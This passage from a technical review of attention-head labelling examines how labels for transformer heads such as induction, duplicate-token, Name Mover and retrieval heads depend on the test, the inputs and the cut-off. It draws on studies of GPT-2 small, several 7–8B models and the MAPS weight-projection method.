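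The researchers also checked how many induction heads were among the heads that mattered for each task. The overlap was largest in GPT-2 small after training on CoQA, where the reported percentage works out to 19 of the model's 24 induction heads. But the method had marked 109 of the model's 144 heads as important, so 24 heads chosen at random would have included about 18 important ones. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, only 2 of the 24 induction heads were among the 80 important heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance. So passing the induction test was a poor guide to whether GPT-2 small relied on a head for these tasks.

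### Changing the input or the criterion

Makou and colleagues measured how often labels change when the test does. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model should predict the target. They look at where each head attends from the last word of the prompt and give it one of four labels:

- previous-token, if it gives more than 0.20 of its attention to the word just before
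- sink, if it gives more than 0.30 to the first token
- induction, if its induction score is above 0.15
- diffuse, for most heads without a clear pattern

If a head passes more than one threshold, the rule compares how far it exceeds each of them.

The researchers ran the test on three draws of input, each with newly sampled words. The draws all shared one template, as in Huang's test, yet only 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label.

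Makou and colleagues also define the induction score differently from Olsson and colleagues. Their score measures attention from the last word to its own earlier copy, whereas the original definition requires attention to the word after that copy, which is the target here. Head D from the earlier example would pass their test and Head C would fail. They acknowledged the difference and repeated the classification with the original criterion. The two versions agreed for 86.9% of the 1,088 heads in the five models.

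That figure overstates how stable the induction label is. Based on the reported percentages, about 27 heads had the label under the first criterion, while 100 showed the original pattern at the same threshold. So at most about 27 of the roughly 945 agreements can be about induction heads. The rest are heads labeled as something else under both versions, usually as sinks or diffuse heads.

Halving or doubling the thresholds had a similar effect, changing between 7% and 35% of labels. Conclusions about groups of heads held up better. For instance, in all 25 combinations of model and threshold, previous-token heads were over-represented among the heads that the model used for both rare and common words, and this was statistically significant in 20. A detector can therefore show that a type of head tends to matter even if it is unreliable at identifying which heads belong to that type.

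### Matching on sound or meaning

All of these tests check for exact repetition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for inspecting heads on ordinary text and describes induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that need only an approximate match. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This cannot be literal induction, because "gleam" has not occurred before, but the two words rhyme.

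The researchers broke the head's attention score down into pairs of features, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to something recognisable. The strongest pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break as it would in a literal induction head, so only the QK circuit was approximate. The same head also performs ordinary induction, for example on repeated uses of "I'm". Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

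Luger and colleagues use an induction score that averages a head's attention over the places in ordinary text where a token repeats exactly. The score helped them find induction heads, but it does not measure fuzzy induction, because it does not count a rhyme or a translation as a repetition. Testing on random tokens does not solve this problem. A word matches itself in both sound and meaning, so a fuzzy head can score as high as a literal one. The translation head, for example, scored 0.85.

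## GPT-2 small: one model whose heads have been labelled many times

Several groups of researchers have labelled the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They all used the same published weights, so when two labels for a head conflict, the cause must be a difference in the test, the input text or the wording of the labels, rather than in the seed, size or architecture. Papers on GPT-2 number layers and heads from zero, so L3H0 is the first head in the fourth layer.

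### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues labelled heads by tracing how the model completes a sentence about John giving a drink to Mary. The sentence names both people, repeats "John", and stops before the recipient's name, so the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

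They found the heads involved with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to one later component:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names.
2. Choose a head and a receiver, such as the final scores or the queries of a later head.
3. Work out what the receiver would get if the chosen head had its output from the second run and every other head kept its original output.
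4. Run the original sentence again with only the receiver changed, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

They started from the final scores and worked backwards, looking each time for heads that affected the ones they had already found. This gave 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where patching showed an effect | Behaviour on these sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Final scores | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
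| Negative Name Mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Final scores | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Queries of the Name Movers | Attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Values or keys of the S-Inhibition heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Values or keys of the S-Inhibition heads | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
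| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Keys of the induction heads | Attend to the word just before |
| Backup Name Mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Final scores, after removal of the Name Movers | Mostly copy names |

Wang and colleagues included heads in the circuit because of their causal effects, but often named them for their attention patterns. The duplicate-token and induction heads, for example, affect the same receivers, and the team separated them by where they attend.

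The S-Inhibition heads send the Name Movers two kinds of information about "John": the name itself and the position where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers built sentences that kept or changed each kind, and patched in the S-Inhibition outputs from those sentences. The results roughly fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. When both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model answers "John". Position matters more than the name itself.

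The information about position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

The induction heads in this circuit therefore have a different role from the one their label normally implies, which is predicting the next word. The label still has support outside the task, because on repeated random tokens L5H5 and L6H9 have two of the five highest induction scores in the model, and both raise the score of the correct token.

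Three other labels were tentative from the start, and Wang and colleagues called the heads "fuzzy". L5H8 gives less than 10% of its attention to the word after the first "John", and L5H9 and L0H10 also attend to other words. L0H10 did not show up in their duplicate-token test on random tokens. On ordinary text, it attends mainly to the current token, and to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name.

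The backup class is mixed as well. It contains the eight otherwise unlabelled heads with an effect above 2% once the Name Movers are removed, a cut-off the researchers call arbitrary. Four behave like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average outputs, 87% of the logit difference remained. But they also searched for sets of circuit heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, close to the whole original difference, so heads outside the list can perform much of the same function. The list also changed between versions, and the abstract of the conference version gives a total of 28 heads.

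### Copy suppression and successor heads

The Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) treats this as one case of a more general behaviour. If earlier layers already predict a word that appears in the text, a head attends to that word and lowers its score. To test for this in the weights, the researchers built queries from the vectors that the model uses to score output words, and built keys from its word embeddings. They then checked whether predicting a word makes the head attend to the same word.

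Most of L10H7's effect on the model's prediction error comes directly from what it writes to the final scores. Up to half of the rest passes through L11H10, the other negative head. Once L10H7 has suppressed a word, L11H10 has less left to suppress. Removing L10H7 therefore makes L11H10 do more, which is another case of ablation understating what a head does. Wang and colleagues had noticed, without explaining it, that the negative heads had less of a negative effect after the Name Movers were removed. This fits the same pattern, since the weaker prediction of "Mary" left less to suppress.

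In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) define a type of head by its output. A successor head takes a token from an ordered series, such as "Monday" or a number, and promotes the next one. They found these heads in models of different sizes and architectures, along with shared "mod 10" features, which group numbers by their last digit. The heads help models predict ordered series in their training data, but they also do other things, and Gould and colleagues call them polysemantic.

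### A survey of all 144 heads

These studies started with a behaviour and looked for the heads responsible for it. In 2024, researchers instead used sparse autoencoders to inspect every head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features match something recognisable.

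For each layer, the researchers trained one autoencoder on the outputs of all 12 heads placed side by side. Each feature is a vector with one slice per head, and the length of a slice roughly measures how much that head contributes to the feature. For each head, they took the ten features in which its slice was longest, looked at the text that activated them, and wrote a short description.

In layers 0 to 3, most features were about single tokens, pairs of tokens and simple syntax. More complex grammar, such as families of related verbs, appeared from layer 4. Layers 5 and 6 were the hardest to interpret, although all ten features for L6H9 were about induction. Layers 7 and 8 had features for time, distance and phrases that give reasons. Layer 9 had some of the most abstract features, including a group about actions involving the eyes. By layer 11, most features made grammatical adjustments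 or completed pairs of tokens.

Only 14 heads had ten features on a single theme, so the researchers estimated that more than 90% of heads do at least two jobs. Eight more heads had one or two exceptions. If these also count as single-purpose, the share with several jobs falls to about 85%. The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. The features of L5H10 tracked several unrelated subjects, which the researchers counted as several jobs, but they said it could also be a general head for tracking context.

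The researchers tested a few descriptions with other methods. L10H2 had features for copying numbers and for completing web addresses, and removing it hurt performance on both tasks much more than removing other heads in its layer. The features also suggested that two induction heads differed, with L5H1 needing several matching tokens in a row and L5H5 needing only one. When they edited real text so that only one token matched, L5H1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still about 0.45.

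Other descriptions were rough guesses. The survey described L1H5 as doing something related to "succession or pairs", which might suggest a successor head. A later project found that the head attends to other members of the current word's category, but not to copies of the word itself. For example, "Monday" attends to "Tuesday" and "Friday", and "red" attends to "blue".

The project traced this to the symmetric part of the QK circuit, which gives a token with vector $x$ the following attention score with itself:

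$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x)^2$$

Here $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of that part. Of the 64 eigenvalues, 33 are negative, so a word along those directions gets a low score with itself. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues made words attend to themselves more. These results describe where L1H5 attends, whereas the successor label applies only to heads that write the next item in a series.

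### L3H0 as a Bloom filter

L3H0 was first labelled as one of the duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) relabelled it as a Bloom filter head and then withdrew that label.

A Bloom filter is a data structure that checks whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses an item that is there, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, and these false positives become more common as it fills up. With $n$ stored items, $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions (rules that assign bits to an item), the false-positive rate is about

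$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

Balogh looked for heads that check in a similar way whether a word has appeared before. The test used sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", along with versions that had no repeated word or used a synonym. A head qualified if it met three conditions:

- A repeated word gave its first occurrence more than three times the attention that an unrepeated word gave a random earlier position.
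- Fewer than 10% of repeated words gave their first occurrence less than 0.01 of the head's attention.
- The average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence was above 0.05.

Four heads passed easily, with attention ratios of 146 (L0H1), 74 (L0H5), 53 (L1H11) and 51 (L3H0). The next-highest ratio was only 2.7.

In a first experiment, L3H0's false-positive rate rose with the number of different words in the text and followed the formula closely. But the texts with more words were also longer. Balogh therefore ran a control in which every text had 200 tokens. Each contained a set number of different tokens, five new tokens as probes, and padding. A false positive was a probe that gave more than 0.1 of the head's attention to the earlier text. These were the rates:

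| Different tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balogh concluded that L3H0 attends to all earlier text whether or not a word has appeared before, and renamed it a prefix-attention head. The control undermines the claim that L3H0 fills up like a Bloom filter, since the head's rate never changes, but it is much weaker evidence for the new name. The ordinary heads in the last column (L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10) score highly as induction heads, and they also reach 100% at every level. Induction heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing to continue. If that token is part of the earlier text, they fail this test even though they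 are doing almost nothing.

Balogh's other results also don't fit with L3H0 attending to everything. It gave the first occurrence of a repeated word 0.277 of its attention on average, compared with 0.005 for a random earlier position in the comparison sentences. On 761 Wikipedia passages, the ratio was still 15.4 for L3H0, while comparison heads averaged 0.6.

Text length may not fully explain the first experiment either. The curve fitted there implies a false-positive rate of about 69% at 50 different tokens. In a second control with 50 different tokens, the rate was 100% at every length from 55 to 200, so something else about the set-up probably differed.

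Only L1H11 kept the strict Bloom filter description, because its rates match the formula almost perfectly. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, and only two of the five rates are informative, because the other three are 100% and any curve that levels off there would match them. L0H1 and L0H5 had fewer false positives than a 64-bit Bloom filter could achieve, so Balogh calls them high-capacity filters.

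Balogh acknowledges that the three remaining heads, L0H5, L0H1 and L1H11, were already known as duplicate-token heads. They rank first, second and fourth in the model by duplicate-token score, while L3H0 ranks 50th.

### The 2026 re-annotation

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, got a very different result for L3H0. They needed reliable labels to test a measure of how much the weights of two heads overlap. Each of a head's weight matrices covers 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and the projection kernel adds up how closely two such subspaces line up:

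$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between matching directions in the two subspaces. The kernel is 64 if the subspaces are identical and about 5.3 on average if they are random.

They based the new labels on attention patterns, not on the kernel. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and averaged each head's attention to the current token (identity) and to its earlier copy (duplicate-token). They also computed the usual induction and previous-token scores. L3H0 had the second-highest duplicate-token score of the 144 heads, at 0.660, behind L0H5 at 0.703. Wang and colleagues had also placed L3H0 in the top three on a similar test. Balogh's rank of 50th is therefore the outlier, and the paper does not explain the difference.

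The identity scores help explain Balogh's control, which mostly measures where a head's attention goes when there is no match. In the second half of each sequence, L0H5 gave 70.3% of its attention to earlier copies, leaving at most 29.7% for the current token. Its identity score over both halves was 0.639, so in the first half, where there were no copies, it must have given the current token at least 98%. It therefore has almost no false positives. L3H0's identity score was only 0.163, so in the first half it gave at most 33% of its attention to the current token and at least two-thirds to earlier tokens. A head like this would fail the control even if it always found real duplicates.

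Of the seven duplicate-token and induction labels in the original circuit, the re-annotation kept L0H1, L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9. It replaced L0H10 with L0H5 and left L5H8 and L5H9 out of the induction class. The three heads that lost their labels are the three Wang and colleagues had called fuzzy. These heads may still do what the circuit paper described on sentences about two people, because the new test used only random tokens.

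A label can pass the re-annotation and still be doubtful. L0H1 ranked third for duplicate tokens with a score of only 0.133, while its identity score was 0.918. In Balogh's sentences, it gave 0.478 of its attention to the first occurrences of repeated words. The difference may be partly due to distance, because the earlier copy is only a few words back in those sentences but 100 tokens back in the random sequences.

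For induction and previous-token heads, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the ten highest scorers of each type and labelled any that had no label yet, so a head's label depends on which one was assigned first. L5H0 became an induction head with a score of 0.425, while L10H1, with 0.474, stayed a Backup Name Mover. Two Name Movers and L10H7, a negative head, were also in the top ten for induction. L10H7 is a particular problem for detectors that use only attention, because its induction score of 0.367 would pass a threshold of 0.3, but Wang and colleagues found that the negative heads lower the score of the next token on repeated sequences.

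The number of induction heads also depends on the labeller. Yamagiwa and colleagues count six, Wang and colleagues included four in their circuit, and Balogh counts 16. L4H11 has the highest previous-token score, 0.988, followed by L3H7 with 0.533, and scores decline gradually after that.

Heads with the same label have somewhat similar weights. On average across the classes, a pair of heads from the same class overlapped more than another pair 81% of the time. But pairs from the same class are so rare that most pairs with a high overlap were not among them. The average precision was 0.047, compared with about 0.001 for random guessing, so this measure could not recover the classes from the weights alone.

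### One head, several names

Two labels for the same head contradict each other only if they predict different results on the same test. Most of the differences below are milder than that:

| Head | Names or descriptions | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token (Wang and colleagues, the 2024 survey, Yamagiwa and colleagues); Bloom filter, then prefix-attention (Balogh) | Real disagreement about how it treats repeated tokens |
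| L4H7 | Weak duplicate-token (the 2024 survey); identity (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | Probably a real disagreement |
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token (Wang and colleagues, Yamagiwa and colleagues); identity (Yamagiwa and colleagues); Bloom filter (Balogh) | Behaviour with and without a nearby match |
| L0H10 | Fuzzy duplicate-token (Wang and colleagues); removed from the class (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | Repeated names or random tokens |
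| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover (Wang and colleagues); copy suppression (*Copy Suppression*) | One task or a general rule |
| L7H9 | S-Inhibition (Wang and colleagues); phrases that give reasons (the 2024 survey) | Different texts, possibly different jobs |
| L10H6 | Backup Name Mover (Wang and colleagues); official titles (the 2024 survey) | Behaviour after ablation or on ordinary text |

Both names for L10H7 are correct, but copy suppression is more useful because it also predicts what the head does outside the original task. The two descriptions of L7H9 can also both be true, but no one could predict either from the other. An auditor who knew only the S-Inhibition label would have no reason to expect features about reasons and justifications.

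L4H7 is harder to classify. On random sequences, it puts 36% of its attention on the current token and less than 3% on an earlier copy of that token, so it fails the usual duplicate-token test. The survey's features came from ordinary text, where the head may behave differently.

It also matters whether the labellers worked independently. Yamagiwa and colleagues started from the circuit paper's list and changed only part of it, so most of their agreement with it is not new evidence. The 2024 survey is a better check because its labeller mostly didn't know which heads had already been studied. The labeller still identified L3H0 as a duplicate-token head from eight of its ten features, and L4H11 as a previous-token head from all ten.

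Language models can repeat old labels without testing them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and gives L5H8 and L6H9 as its standard examples of induction heads. L5H8 is one of the fuzzy heads that the re-annotation dropped. The answer omits L5H5, which scored 0.927, from its examples.

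## Retrieval heads: how the test decides which heads qualify

Researchers have mostly looked for retrieval heads, which copy facts out of long documents, in models with billions of parameters and far more heads than GPT-2 small. They score every head on the same test, rather than studying each one individually, and label those above a cut-off as retrieval heads. Which heads qualify therefore depends on the test and the cut-off.

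### The needle-in-a-haystack test

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieval heads using a test called needle-in-a-haystack. A researcher hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. For example, the needle may recommend a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco.

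As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle for which the head gets credit:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, and $g_h$ is the set credited to head $h$. For example, if each word of the needle "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" is one token, a head that attends to "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park" as the model writes them, but to something else during the other three words, scores 3/6 = 0.5.

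Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads passed. Between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero, and the rest scored between 0 and 0.1.

An average score of 0.1 can mean that a head copies a tenth of the needle in every test or the whole needle in a tenth of the tests, so Wu and colleagues also measured how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test, as did 36 heads in a similar version of Yi-6B. Weaker heads were active only for certain tokens or texts.

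The score rises when a head attends to a token that the model then produces, but it doesn't measure what the head writes, so a copy-suppression head like L10H7 in GPT-2 small could pass.

Masking experiments by Wu and colleagues provide evidence that retrieval heads help with copying. When they masked the top 50 retrieval heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, while masking random heads did much less harm. Masking only the strongest heads tended to produce incomplete answers, such as one that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. As more heads were masked, the models made up answers more often.

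### A simpler detector on four models

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a detector that needs less compute than Wu's. The needle was a secret passphrase of five random characters, hidden in text from public-domain books. Bayram's detector checks only the position where the answer should appear and counts how often a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere in the needle. Wu's detector covers the whole answer and requires a match with the exact token. Both use a threshold of 0.1, but the thresholds aren't equivalent because the two scores measure different things.

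| Model | Heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% |

The counts depend somewhat on the sample of tests. With three different samples, Llama-2-7B had 42, 36 and 33 retrieval heads.

Llama-3.1 and Qwen use grouped-query attention, which could inflate the count if all the heads that share a set of keys passed together. Bayram found that this was rare. In each model, only one group consisted entirely of retrieval heads.

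Bayram then zeroed the outputs of all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2. Recall, the share of passphrases that the model reproduced exactly, fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Zeroing 87 other heads chosen at random left it at 1.00. In Qwen, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered recall to 0.58, and zeroing random heads again had no effect.

This is strong evidence that the group matters in OLMo-2, but it doesn't show that each of the 87 heads matters. The list may also be incomplete. Qwen still reproduced more than half of the passphrases without its listed heads, so other heads must have been able to reproduce them.

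### How far two detectors agree

Bayram checked the detector against a stricter one, which gives the model the correct answer and measures each head's attention from each token of that answer to the needle. Bayram ranked the heads by each score, took the same number of top heads from each ranking, and measured how much the two sets overlapped.

The measure was the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each detector selects ten heads and four are on both lists, the lists contain 16 different heads, so the overlap is 4/16 = 25%, even though each list shares 40% of its heads with the other.

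The overlap was 22% in Qwen and 47% in OLMo-2, which means the lists had about 36% of their heads in common in Qwen and 64% in OLMo-2. This is much higher than chance, since two random lists of 59 heads from Qwen would have an overlap of about 4%. But two people labeling Qwen's heads with different detectors would disagree about most of the heads on their lists.

An earlier comparison found a similar gap. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored heads by how much they attend from the words of a question to the passages that answer it. They used 70 realistic questions instead of artificial needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by Wu's score.

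Zhang and colleagues then masked each set of 32 heads and ran the needle test. Masking the heads they had chosen made the model fail almost completely, while masking the heads chosen by Wu's score did much less damage. So even for the needle test, Wu's score was not the best way to find the heads the model depends on.

### Why the group can matter when its members change

Bayram also tested whether a causal result would hold with the other detector, using a gentler intervention than zeroing whole heads. The models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors at different speeds, and the slow pairs are the most useful for relating distant tokens. Bayram zeroed the slowest-rotating dimensions, an eighth of the total, in half of the heads on each list.

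In Qwen, this lowered recall by 0.925 with the first detector's heads and by 1.00 with the stricter detector's, compared with zeroing the fastest-rotating dimensions. The conclusion that retrieval depends on the slow dimensions held for both sets of heads, even though they overlapped by only 14%.

Redundancy could explain this. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, 20 of which (numbered 1 to 20) carry the answer, and it needs at least 12 of those 20 to answer correctly. One detector lists 25 heads, including numbers 1 to 12, and the other lists 25, including numbers 9 to 20. Only four heads are on both lists, so the overlap is 4 of 46 distinct heads, or about 9%. Masking either list leaves eight useful heads, so the model fails. Masking 25 random heads would usually remove at most one of the 20, so the model would still succeed.

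Bayram's other results fit this explanation. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the slow dimensions in the top 30 of 101 retrieval heads lowered recall by only 0.045. Changing them in 51 heads lowered it by 0.585, and changing them in all 101 lowered it by 0.975. Evidently the model could still retrieve without some of these heads, but not without most of them.

The choice of detector did matter in Mistral-7B. With the first detector, changing the listed heads lowered recall by 0.205, while changing the same number of unlisted heads in the same layers lowered it to 0.585. The detector had apparently missed the heads that mattered most. With the stricter detector, changing the listed heads lowered recall by 1.00, and changing unlisted heads had no effect. A researcher who used only the first detector might have concluded that retrieval in Mistral was not concentrated in particular heads.

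### Retrieval-transition heads

The standard needle test only requires copying within one language. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) changed it so that the needle and the answer are in different languages, for example an English needle and a German answer. A head gets credit if its largest attention weight falls on the English word that corresponds to the German word the model is writing. Patel and colleagues call heads that pass this test retrieval-transition heads.

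Another language model matched the words across languages. A human checked a sample of its English–Chinese matches and found a precision of 0.67, so the scores contain some noise.

They also ran Wu's original test on Qwen2.5-7B in five languages and compared the two rankings. The number of heads in common depends heavily on how far down the rankings one looks:

| Language | Top 15 | Top 25 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
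|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 10 | 26 | 63 |
| German | 2 | 8 | 28 | 71 |
| Chinese | 6 | 10 | 30 | 62 |
| Swahili | 2 | 10 | 27 | 57 |
| Afrikaans | 0 | 8 | 25 | 57 |

The strongest transition heads and the strongest retrieval heads are mostly different. The strongest transition heads were mainly in the middle layers, whereas many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last few. But the top 100 heads of each type overlap by more than half, compared with about 13 heads expected by chance. It is therefore easier to distinguish the two types by their strongest heads than to sort every head into one or the other.

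Masking transition heads also lowered accuracy more than masking retrieval heads did. On school maths problems in four languages, Llama-3.1-8B got 60.7% right with no heads masked, 52.0% with 25 random heads masked, 38.9% with the top 25 retrieval heads masked, and 6.7% with the top 25 transition heads masked.

This supports dividing the type, but the new name may be too narrow. Masking transition heads lowered accuracy on the English maths problems from 73.2% to 3.6%, although the task involves no translation. Patel and colleagues suggest that the heads convert the model's internal concepts into whichever language it is writing.

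Transition heads may also have a more general role in producing coherent text. Patel and colleagues examined German questions from a reasoning benchmark that Qwen answered correctly until they masked retrieval heads or transition heads. When they masked retrieval heads, 13% of the wrong answers were incoherent, compared with 64% when they masked transition heads.

### A kind of head or a cut-off on a scale

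If retrieval heads are a natural kind, they form a distinct group even without a chosen threshold, and different tests should find roughly the same heads. The group will change with the threshold and the test if these heads are only the top of a continuous scale.

Some evidence suggests that retrieval heads are a natural kind. About half of all heads have a score of zero, and a small number copy something in every test. The strong heads also persist when a model is trained further. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the scores of base models and of versions derived from them. In the small models of *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), one design had an average of four retrieval heads after initial training, kept all of them during further training and gained three more.

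The best evidence that quite different tests can select mostly the same heads comes from a study of vision-language models. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) looked for heads that help these models read text in images, and separately ran the needle test on ordinary text. In Qwen2-VL, 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads for reading images were also in the top 20 for the needle test, depending on whether the image contained text, a table or a formula.

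Nothing obvious separates a head that scores 0.09 from one that scores 0.11, and researchers have set very different thresholds. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, counted every head scoring above zero. Patel and colleagues used 0.01 and attributed that threshold to Wu and colleagues, who had used 0.1. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses "retrieval heads" to mean heads whose output promotes the correct answer, regardless of where they attend.

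| Source | What a head must do | Cut-off | Heads that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Attend most to the needle token being written | Score above 0.1 | 3% to 6% |
| Bayram | Attend most to any needle token | Score above 0.1 | 4.1% to 8.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Same as Wu, on question-answering tasks | Score above 0 | 129 in one version of Llama-3-8B (about 13%) |
| Patel and colleagues | Same as Wu, in at least one of five languages | Score of 0.01 or more | 18% to 26% |
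| *Shared Lexical Task Representations* | Have the answer among the ten tokens decoded from its output | At least 10% of prompts | Varies by task |

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) set its cutoff at the top 5% of heads because masking the top 1% left much of a model's retrieval ability intact, while masking the top 10% made its output repetitive. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it doesn't show that there is a natural gap at 5%.

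The scores also depend on the task. Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of all heads across tasks, using a similarity measure on which 1 means the scores are in identical proportions. Two question-answering tasks had a similarity of 0.84 in Llama-3 and 0.87 in Mistral. A task that required the model to give the number of the document supporting a claim had a similarity of between 0.44 and 0.74 to the question-answering tasks.

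Different heads are active from one token to the next, even within one answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 238 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B met Wu's criterion for at least one token, and about 13 met it at a time. The average Jaccard overlap between the active heads and the fixed top 20 was 0.35. Masking the heads active at each step did more harm than masking the same number from the fixed list.

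Lin and colleagues' comparison suggests that the active heads come from a slightly larger fixed pool. They conclude the opposite because the overlap fell to 0.12 when they used the top 100 instead, but with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't be higher than about 0.13. If the reported figures are averages over the same steps, at least 12 of the 13 active heads were usually in the top 100, and at least seven were in the top 20.

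These results are consistent with a small group of strong retrieval heads and many weaker ones, with no clear boundary between them. It is reasonable to say that a model has retrieval heads, and to call a head a retrieval head if it scores highly on several tests. For a head near the threshold, the score and the test used are more informative than the label, which matters if an audit has to rely on individual heads.

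Even strong retrieval heads may work differently in different models. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 16 heads in each model whose attention best linked a question to its answer in a long text. In Llama-3.1-8B, these heads tended to attend to the token just after a word that also appeared in the question, much like induction heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, they attended to the matching word itself. Masking them lowered the score on a set of long-text tasks from 82.5 to 54.4 in Llama and from 71.5 to 44.1 in Qwen, well below the typical score after masking random heads from the same layers. The two groups are similarly important for retrieval, but an explanation of how they work in Llama would be wrong for Qwen.

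## MAPS: classifying heads from their weights

MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS) infers what a head does from its weights. It needs no input texts, whereas every detector for retrieval heads depends on the texts that researchers give the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024; ACL 2025) describe the method in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They apply it only to the OV circuit, so a MAPS label describes what a head writes when it attends to a token, but not which tokens it attends to.

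### Turning weights into a table of tokens

MAPS starts from the table that Elhage and colleagues used to look for copying. Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $U$ the unembedding matrix, which converts a vector into a score for every token. The table is

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U$$

and has one row and one column per token. The row for "France" lists how much the head raises or lowers the score of every token when it attends to "France". Researchers call this step vocabulary projection.

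Elhage and colleagues had used projection on models with one or two attention layers. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extended it to full-sized models, mainly GPT-2 medium, and to every kind of weight matrix. Projection also makes models easier to compare, because raw weights from two training runs don't line up, while a token such as "France" is the same in all models with the same vocabulary. When Dar and colleagues projected the weights of two separately trained BERT models, each layer of one aligned well with the layer at the same depth in the other.

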